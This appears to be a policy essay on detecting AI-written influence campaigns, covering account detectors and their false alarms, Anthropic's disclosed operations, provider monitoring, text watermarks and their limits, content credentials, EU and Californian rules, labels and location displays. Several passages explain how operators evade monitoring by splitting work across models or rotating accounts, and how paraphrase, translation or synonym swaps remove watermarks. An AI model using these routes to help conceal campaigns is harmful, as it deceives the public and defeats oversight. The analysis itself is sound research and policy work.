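Detectors that judged each account separately performed worst on unfamiliar operators. On equal numbers of operation and ordinary accounts, the F1 score of a detector that read only the text fell from 0.88 for operators it had trained on to 0.52 for new ones, which is close to guessing. The score of a detector that looked for behaviour shared between accounts fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Most of the simulated accounts that pursued engagement became easier to detect because they learned to repost emotional material quickly, as many archived campaigns had done. An operator may therefore have to choose between reaching people and staying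 hidden.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report much higher accuracy in *TRACE-Bot*. By combining text, profiles and behaviour, they correctly classified 98.46 and 97.50 per cent of accounts in two collections that included accounts run by language models. They sensibly used text detectors' scores as supporting evidence. But one of the collections came from a simulation, and even 98.46 per cent accuracy would produce many false alarms where fakes are rare. If one account in a hundred were fake and the error rate were the same for real and fake accounts, only about 39 per cent of flagged accounts would be fake.

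Detecting machine-run accounts is a different task from detecting coordination. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) checked 27,270 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for duplicate posts, matching schedules, similar names and self-replies. Only 13.7 per cent showed any of these signs of coordination.

### Sincere partisans who look coordinated

People with the same politics read the same sources, repeat the same slogans and post at the same moments. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how often their detectors misclassified this similarity as a campaign. When set to find 80 per cent of the channels in the quietest campaign, the detector based on meaning wrongly flagged 27 per cent of Iran-aligned channels, 16 per cent of pro-Russian ones, 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones.

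The two detectors were biased in opposite directions. During the June 2025 war, the detector based on shared words flagged five of only eight Israeli channels (62.5 per cent), compared with 8 per cent of Palestinian and Arab ones. The researchers assumed that none of the real channels had coordinated, but some of the state-aligned ones may have, so the true rate of false accusation could be lower. Even so, a platform using either detector would investigate some political communities far more than others.

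When a campaign persuades people, a detector can wrongly flag them as part of it. In a simulated version of Telegram, ordinary channels that saw campaign posts began to restate the claims in their own words. In each of two runs, the detector flagged roughly 65 ordinary channels, 11 of which had done this. Suspending the account of someone whom propaganda has persuaded would punish a victim of the operation.

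Olejnik suggests looking for personas that stay unusually consistent across different subjects. This might expose some automated accounts, but committed activists are also consistent. Evidence that one operator controls several accounts, such as a shared login or payment, would be much safer grounds for a ban.

### What exposed nine operations

The operations that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show which clues have worked in practice. The second column shows how each investigation started, and the third gives evidence that helped connect or attribute the activity.

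| Operation | Where the investigation began | Connecting evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | Outside tip from All Eyes on Wagner | Reporting that identified the people involved |
| LKM Company, France | Existing investigations in the region | Near-identical articles within three minutes; about 70 sites behind one shared deployment |
| BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Malaysia | Internal detections | Domains, hosting addresses, code and fake accounts |
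| Russian state media | Internal detections | Claude's output matched published text |
| Iranian state institutions | Internal investigations | Users named their employers; documents had official branding |
| Invented news, Bangladesh | Internal investigations | Automation scripts and a fixed output format |
| Iranian exiles | Internal investigations | The same instructions in every workspace; references to the movement's leaders |
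| Kenyan tweets | Tip from OpenAI about an operator who had returned after a ban | Identical messages about the tariff in different conversations |
| United Arab Emirates | Internal investigations | An instruction file that named senior officials as recipients |

Two of the nine investigations began with an outside tip. The other seven began with Anthropic's own "internal detections", a term that could mean either software or an analyst noticed the activity first. A detector of machine-written text would have added little, because Anthropic already knew Claude had written the material.

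The French case shows the value of combining clues. An honest news agency might also supply nearly identical articles to several papers, but the shared deployment tied the sites to one Claude account, which made that explanation much less likely.

### What AI companies can monitor, and what it costs users

An AI company can avoid much of the base-rate problem by looking at an account's requests over time. Many people ask for help with a political post, but very few ask for batches of 50 tweets from invented citizens or for software to manage a thousand fake accounts. Anthropic says it trains its systems to detect signs of such planning.

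This monitoring examines conversations that users expect to be private. Someone may use a chatbot to draft a complaint about an employer or a criticism of a government, then decide not to publish it. Suppose 10 million accounts write about politics and 1,000 belong to operators. A screening system that catches 90 per cent of operators and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand would produce 900 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If staff read the conversations behind every alarm, they would read those of about eleven innocent people for each operator caught. Anthropic's report gives no false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't judge how realistic this example is.

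Tools that identify writers from their text could be especially harmful to people who rely on anonymity. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the username behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users from the text alone, without searching the web or seeing a list of suspects. Such a tool could help an investigator look for an operator's other accounts, but also help a government look for a dissident's.

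Monitoring by AI companies misses operators who run their own models, and customers of commercial services can also evade it. Some use intermediaries or rotate through accounts. An operator can get a slogan from one company's model and the comments from another's, so that neither company sees the whole plan.

Companies can close some of these gaps by sharing leads. Anthropic gave other companies a sample of the French network's domains and X accounts, along with the identifier of the shared deployment. Platforms can check these details against their own records without reading anyone's conversations with Claude. But a shared list can spread a mistake, so each company needs to check the evidence itself before it bans an account.

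## Watermarks, content credentials and disclosure laws

A company that makes a language model can have it leave a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in its choice of words. The company can later test a text for that pattern to check whether its model wrote it, instead of guessing from the style. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now mark at least some of their models' text this way, and European law has required it since August 2026. But a watermark doesn't show who is using the model, which is what readers of a covert campaign mainly need to know.

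### A toy watermark

Suppose a model has written "Power bills have" and could continue equally well with "risen" or "jumped". The company's secret key is 7. Under the company's rule, the model adds the key to the letter counts of the previous word and the candidate word, and favours the candidate if the total is even.

| Text so far | Candidates and their totals | Favoured word |
| --- | --- | --- |
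| Power bills have … | risen: 4 + 5 + 7 = 16; jumped: 4 + 6 + 7 = 17 | risen |
| … this winter, and … | many: 3 + 4 + 7 = 14; several: 3 + 7 + 7 = 17 | many |
| … families are … | struggling: 3 + 10 + 7 = 20; failing: 3 + 7 + 7 = 17 | struggling |

The model picks the favoured word three times out of four. A person who doesn't know the key picks it about half the time. The detector has the key, so it can repeat the sums and count. If a text contains n such choices and f of them went to the favoured word, its score is

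z = (f − n/2) / (√n / 2)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give. In a short comment with 16 choices, the model averages 12 favoured words, so z is 2. Chance alone produces 12 or more about 4 per cent of the time. In an article with 100 choices, the model averages 75 and z is 5, a score that chance would produce about once in 3.5 million texts. If the company tolerates false alarms on 1 per cent of human texts, its detector catches about 40 per cent of the comments and nearly all of the articles.

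A real scheme uses a much longer key and scrambles the sums, so outsiders can't easily work out which words it favours.

### SynthID-Text and its detection rates

The toy model uses favoured words more often than it otherwise would, which could make its prose slightly worse. Google's SynthID-Text can avoid this. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) explains that the model draws several candidate words at random from its own probabilities, and the key gives each one a number. A knockout tournament between the candidates then selects one, usually one with a higher number.

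Suppose the model would choose "grey" 60 per cent of the time and "overcast" 40 per cent, and it draws twice. It draws "grey" both times with probability 0.36. It draws one of each with probability 0.48, and the key then selects "grey" in about half of all contexts. The overall chance of "grey" is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, the same as without the watermark. The text still contains a pattern that the detector can look for, because the key determines the word whenever the two draws differ. After "2 + 2 =", both draws give "4", so the key has no effect. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker watermark than loose prose.

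Google tested SynthID on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no loss of quality in this mode, according to Nature Asia. SynthID also detected watermarked text better than earlier methods, but Google DeepMind (2024) warned that it "isn't a silver bullet".

Independent results are more modest. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version on two open-weight models, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked text. OpenAI tested its own watermark, textGrain, at the same false-positive rate. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) gives some of the results, and *AI가 쓴 글 식별한다"⋯오픈AI, EU 규제 맞춰 워터마크 도입* (정, 2026) gives the figures on replaced words. Lengths are in tokens, the words and word fragments that models produce; 200 tokens is about 150 English words.

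| Watermark and text | Share detected |
| --- | --- |
| SynthID-Text, 200 tokens of prose | 39% |
| SynthID-Text, 400 tokens of prose | 56–59% |
| textGrain, 200 tokens about psychology | About 80% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens about psychology | About 95% |
| textGrain, 400 tokens, in the editing test | 92% |
| The same, with 10% of words replaced by synonyms | 66% |
| The same, with 25% of words replaced | 17% |

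The gap between the two watermarks may not mean much, because the models and subjects differed and Nemecek and colleagues used a simpler detector than the one Google's researchers favour. The simpler detector did barely better than chance on computer code.

Light editing probably caused such a steep fall, even though three-quarters of the words were still the model's, because the key works on the preceding words as well as the candidate. If four preceding words determine which candidate the key favours, a choice keeps its signal only when all five words are unchanged. Replacing a tenth of the words at random leaves the signal in 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, of choices, and replacing a quarter leaves it in 0.75⁵, or 24 per cent.

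Having another model reword the text does more damage to the watermark. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), the detector found the SynthID mark in only 59 texts, a fifth of those marked, and paraphrasing removed it from 58 of them. The same paper cites a 2025 test in which the detection rate was 50 per cent after paraphrasing and 23 per cent after translation. The outcome depends a lot on the rewriting tool and the test, but an operator who passes Claude's text through a second model has a good chance of losing the mark without trying to.

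The watermark can also appear on text that a person composed. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chose every word. If a refugee wrote a statement in Tigrinya and had Claude translate it into English, the translation would be watermarked as surely as a propagandist's text.

### Fifty comments tested together

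Most social media posts are far too short for watermark detection. An investigator could partly solve this by testing the posts of several suspected accounts as one text. In the toy scheme, fifty comments with 16 choices each contain 800 choices, and the combined text would have an average z of about 14. Fifty posts from the Kenyan marketer might therefore give a clear signal, even though a single post would give almost none.

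That signal would show that the accounts had used Claude, but not that one person ran them, since fifty unconnected customers would produce the same result. The investigator also needs a reason to group those fifty accounts in the first place, and that reason is probably better evidence than the watermark.

### False alarms that depend on the key

Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, found that watermark detectors can wrongly flag human writing more often than their makers advertise. Many schemes have a stated false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but this is an average over all possible keys, and a company uses only one. If nine keys in ten never flag human text and the tenth flags 10 per cent of it, the average is still 1 per cent, but a company using the tenth key has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent.

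In the version of textGrain that Dao and colleagues rebuilt from OpenAI's technical report, the average false-alarm rate stayed close to 1 per cent, but some keys went well above it. SynthID's makers set the threshold for its usual detector using a sample of human text, and the threshold can fail on text unlike that sample. On Python code, the detector's false-alarm rate was too high with every key that Dao and colleagues tried.

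Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold for schemes of the first kind. If the average false-alarm rate over keys is at most t, then at most a share t/a of the keys can have a rate above a. To ensure that no more than 0.5 per cent of keys have a rate above 0.5 per cent, a company would set t to 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000. They found that this change reduced detection only slightly for most watermarks. Detection would fall much more for short texts, however. In the toy scheme, the detector would still catch about 85 per cent of the 100-choice articles, but only 1 per cent of the 16-choice comments.

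### Who marks text, and who can check it

| Company | Text it marks | Who can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool for Gemini's text, though the method is public |
| Anthropic | All text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Eligible regulators, police, media, researchers, civil society groups and some businesses |
| OpenAI | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, in a rollout announced in October 2026; elsewhere, only if a developer switches it on | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |

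According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company has extended watermarking to many models from before August 2026, though six of them may not carry the mark reliably under some developer settings. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with "significant limitations". OpenAI's regional approach leaves a large gap for influence operations, since the Chinese operators who wrote about American data centres would have received unmarked text unless their connection appeared to come from the EU.

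About 190 organisations, including Meta and Microsoft, have signed the EU's code on marking AI-generated content, but each company that watermarks has its own method and key. To test a suspicious article, a journalist would have to ask every company separately, and even if none of them detected a watermark, an open-weight model might still have written it. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, suggests a central service that would send a text to each participating company's detector. Puccetti also warns that someone can change what a marked text says while leaving most of the mark intact, so that the altered text appears to come from a company's model.

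A watermark could in principle identify the customer. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a different key and then check which key matched a text. Anthropic says its watermark carries no identifying information, but nobody outside the company can confirm this because the keys are secret. Customer keys would help Anthropic connect seventy fake news sites to one account. They would also let it trace an anonymous leaflet to the person who drafted it, and a government could then demand that person's name.

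### What a content credential signs

A content credential is a signed note attached to a file. Anthropic, camera makers and photo-editing companies all use an open standard for these notes called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When Claude makes a picture, Anthropic's software writes in the file's metadata that Claude made or processed it, without identifying the customer, and signs the note with Anthropic's private cryptographic key. Anyone can check that the signature is Anthropic's and that nobody has altered the signed material.

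Plain text cannot hold a content credential. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) defines free-form text as a raw sequence of characters with no container around it. A PDF can hold a credential, but copying a paragraph from it into a comment box transfers only the characters. Images can also lose their credentials when someone takes a screenshot or changes the file format. OpenAI has therefore added SynthID watermarks to its images, alongside the credentials, since May 2026.

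Credentials could do more for honest publishers. A broadcaster that signs its videos lets viewers distinguish them from clips on an imitation site like the one CopyCop built. This works only if viewers check for a signature and find its absence suspicious. So much genuine material is now unsigned that they have little reason to be suspicious.

Content credentials are nearly useless against a slanted article under an invented byline. The operator publishes the text on a web page without the signed record. Even if the record survived, it would show that the text was made with Claude but not that the reporter was invented.

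### Article 50 and the human editor

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers generated text, has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but not the start of Article 50, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. According to the law firm Cobalt, companies whose generative systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output, and they don't have to mark content that was in circulation before August.

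The article requires companies that provide generative systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it, as far as this is technically feasible. People and organisations that use such systems professionally must tell readers when they publish machine-written text to inform the public "on matters of public interest". They are exempt from this disclosure if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

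Under the voluntary code, companies that sign need not watermark texts under 200 tokens, and they may restrict their text detectors to verified experts while the results remain unreliable. Publishers that sign and want to use the editorial exemption must record who is responsible, with contact details, and make those details public. Established media can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

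LKM Company's articles show how the exemption would work. The French agency's software could publish them without anyone reading them. If the agency published that way today, it would have to label its political stories as AI-generated. Crediting them to an invented reporter would not exempt the agency, because only a real person or organisation can hold editorial responsibility. But if an employee read each article and the agency accepted responsibility itself, Article 50 would not require it to mention AI, and it could still use the invented name.

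Disclosure rules would constrain Bogus Bylines even less. If an editor in the EU had accepted one of its articles in good faith, the exemption would apply because the editor had reviewed the text and the outlet was responsible for it, even though nobody at the outlet knew who had written it.

The exemption makes sense for ordinary journalism. A newspaper that uses a model to tidy a reporter's copy is still responsible for the result, and readers would learn very little from a label on every such article. The drafters were addressing the problem of machines operating without supervision, which differs from that of people supervising a model to produce deceptive content.

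### California's act and the EU's advertising rules

California's AI Transparency Act took effect in the same week as Article 50. It requires the makers of large generative systems to offer a free detection tool and to put hidden disclosures in generated pictures, video and audio, but it does not cover text. A fake local news site might therefore have a mark on the generated photograph of its reporter but none on the article.

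The EU's regulation on political advertising comes closer to addressing the deception in these operations. Since October 2025 it has required political advertisements to carry a label and to name the sponsor, the amount spent and the vote or law concerned. It exempts opinions people express in a personal capacity, and editorial content unless a third party has specifically paid for it. It also bars most sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before an election.

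If a client pays an agency for a slanted article meant to swing a vote in the EU, the article is probably an advertisement under these rules, whether a person or a model wrote it, and would have to name the client. Neither an invented byline nor an accurate AI label would meet that requirement. The rule is hard to enforce against covert sponsors because someone has to find the payment first. The regulation also led Google and Meta to stop selling all political advertisements in the EU, which took a legal channel away from honest campaigners but did not stop fake accounts from posting.

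### What an "AI-generated" label does to readers

Slanted text may be no less convincing when it is correctly labelled as AI-generated. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans machine-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95 per cent of participants who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to their attitudes, judgement of the message's accuracy or willingness to share it.

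Labels seem to affect trust in news. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants found headlines labelled "AI-generated" less accurate and were less willing to share them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false, and it was equally strong for true and false headlines. Participants assumed the label meant that AI had done all the work.

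The two results are consistent if the label leads readers to doubt reported facts but not to reject arguments they can judge for themselves. Slanted text often consists of such arguments. A label that only honest publishers used could even help covert operators, because their unlabelled articles would look more reliable by comparison.

A label that identifies the speaker may work better than one that identifies AI-generated content. Jack Nassetta and Kimberly Gross (2020) tested labels stating that the Russian government funded RT. The labels reduced the effect of a misleading RT video about elections, but only when they were prominent enough for viewers to notice. Platforms have lately put more effort into identifying AI-generated content. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Substack has built Pangram's detector into its service and that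 LinkedIn is testing a button for reporting what "seems like AI slop".

### Showing where an account is based

In November 2025 X began to display the country or region where each account was based. Within hours, users had found popular accounts with names and pictures suggesting American patriots that X placed in Nigeria, Bangladesh or eastern Europe. The location label exposed these accounts whether or not their owners used a language model, which no watermark could have done. Many of the owners probably wanted the money X pays to popular accounts, so a foreign location is weak evidence of a government campaign, but it is good evidence that an owner isn't where they claim to be.

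The display was also sometimes wrong. X withdrew the field showing where accounts were created because its data on older accounts were unreliable. The display placed Motasem Dalloul, a journalist reporting from Gaza, in Poland, and he had to post a video from Gaza to answer the accusations that followed. Travel and VPNs can also make the location wrong, though X shows a warning when it suspects a VPN.

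X's display of account locations can be misleading in Iran. The government blocks X, so ordinary Iranians use VPNs and often appear to be abroad. Some accounts that X did place in Iran belonged to officials and journalists with privileged access to the uncensored internet, and the exposure embarrassed them. But a dissident whose VPN failed could also have appeared to be in Iran. X lets users display a region instead of a country, which lowers the risk, although "West Asia" still narrows the search for someone the authorities already suspect.

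An operator who knows about the location display can rent a connection in the country they claim to be in, as the Chinese operators did to reach ChatGPT. Honest users will mostly show their true location. Over time, the display may therefore catch careless impostors but make the false locations of careful ones more believable.

### Naming the buyer and the foreign client

Platforms can demand more from advertisers, because someone has to pay for each advertisement. Since 2018, Facebook has required political advertisers in the United States to confirm their identity and location and to show who paid. In October 2018, reporters at VICE applied to run 100 advertisements, each naming a different US senator as the buyer, and Facebook approved them all. It had checked that a real person was placing the advertisements, but not whether the "paid for by" line was true. Victor Le Pochat and colleagues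 later found that, worldwide, Facebook missed 61 per cent more undeclared political advertisements than it detected.

Verification does little against operators who rely on fake comments instead of advertisements, as the network run from Israel mostly did.

Under the American Foreign Agents Registration Act, someone who does political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign client generally has to register with the Justice Department. They must also label the material they distribute, even if it is accurate.

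In September 2024 prosecutors used the act against two employees of RT, whom they accused of secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company that published videos by well-known American commentators. The money supposedly came from an invented investor called Eduard Grigoriann. Much of the material was ordinary partisan opinion, which the commentators could lawfully have published with their own funds. The case rested on bank transfers and messages, and a text detector would not have helped. In February 2025, however, Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the act only for conduct resembling traditional espionage.

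Governments can also use registration against critics. Russia declared Meduza a "foreign agent" in 2021, and the outlet lost most of its advertisers within days. The American act defines foreign agents more narrowly, and a defendant has some chance of winning in court, but a law that forces people to disclose foreign support is dangerous if officials can decide who counts as foreign.

### Who is speaking, or only whether a machine helped

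| Measure | What it can reveal | A slanted article under an invented byline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text watermark | That a particular company's model wrote or edited the text | Looks the same as an honest author's AI-assisted article |
| Content credential | Which tool or publisher signed a file | No record once the operator copies the text |
| Article 50 label | That a machine wrote the text | No label needed if a human reviews it and a real publisher takes responsibility |
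| California's act | That a machine made a picture, video or recording | Text not covered |
| EU political advertising rules | The sponsor | Sponsor named if the article counts as an advertisement and the sponsor complies |
| X's location display | The apparent country of an account | Can contradict the invented reporter's biography |
| Advertiser verification | The person or organisation buying an advertisement | Applies only if the operator pays to promote the article |
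| Foreign-agent registration | The foreign client | Client named if the agent registers or investigators find the payment |

The first four measures would apply equally to a covert campaign and an honest writer using the same software. The others address the deception, but they depend on operators telling the truth or on someone discovering that they haven't.

They also differ in who needs to learn the answer. X could use location data to look for accounts posing as Texans without showing anyone's country to the public, and a platform could check an advertiser's passport without publishing their home address. Keeping the information inside the company protects dissidents from their neighbours and their governments, at least until a government demands it. But the public then has to take the company's word for what it found, as with Meta's takedowns and OpenAI's attributions. The case for publishing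 the sponsor's name is much stronger for paid political messages, because a sponsor is buying influence over other people's votes, while a person posting their own opinion has done nothing that requires them to give up their anonymity.
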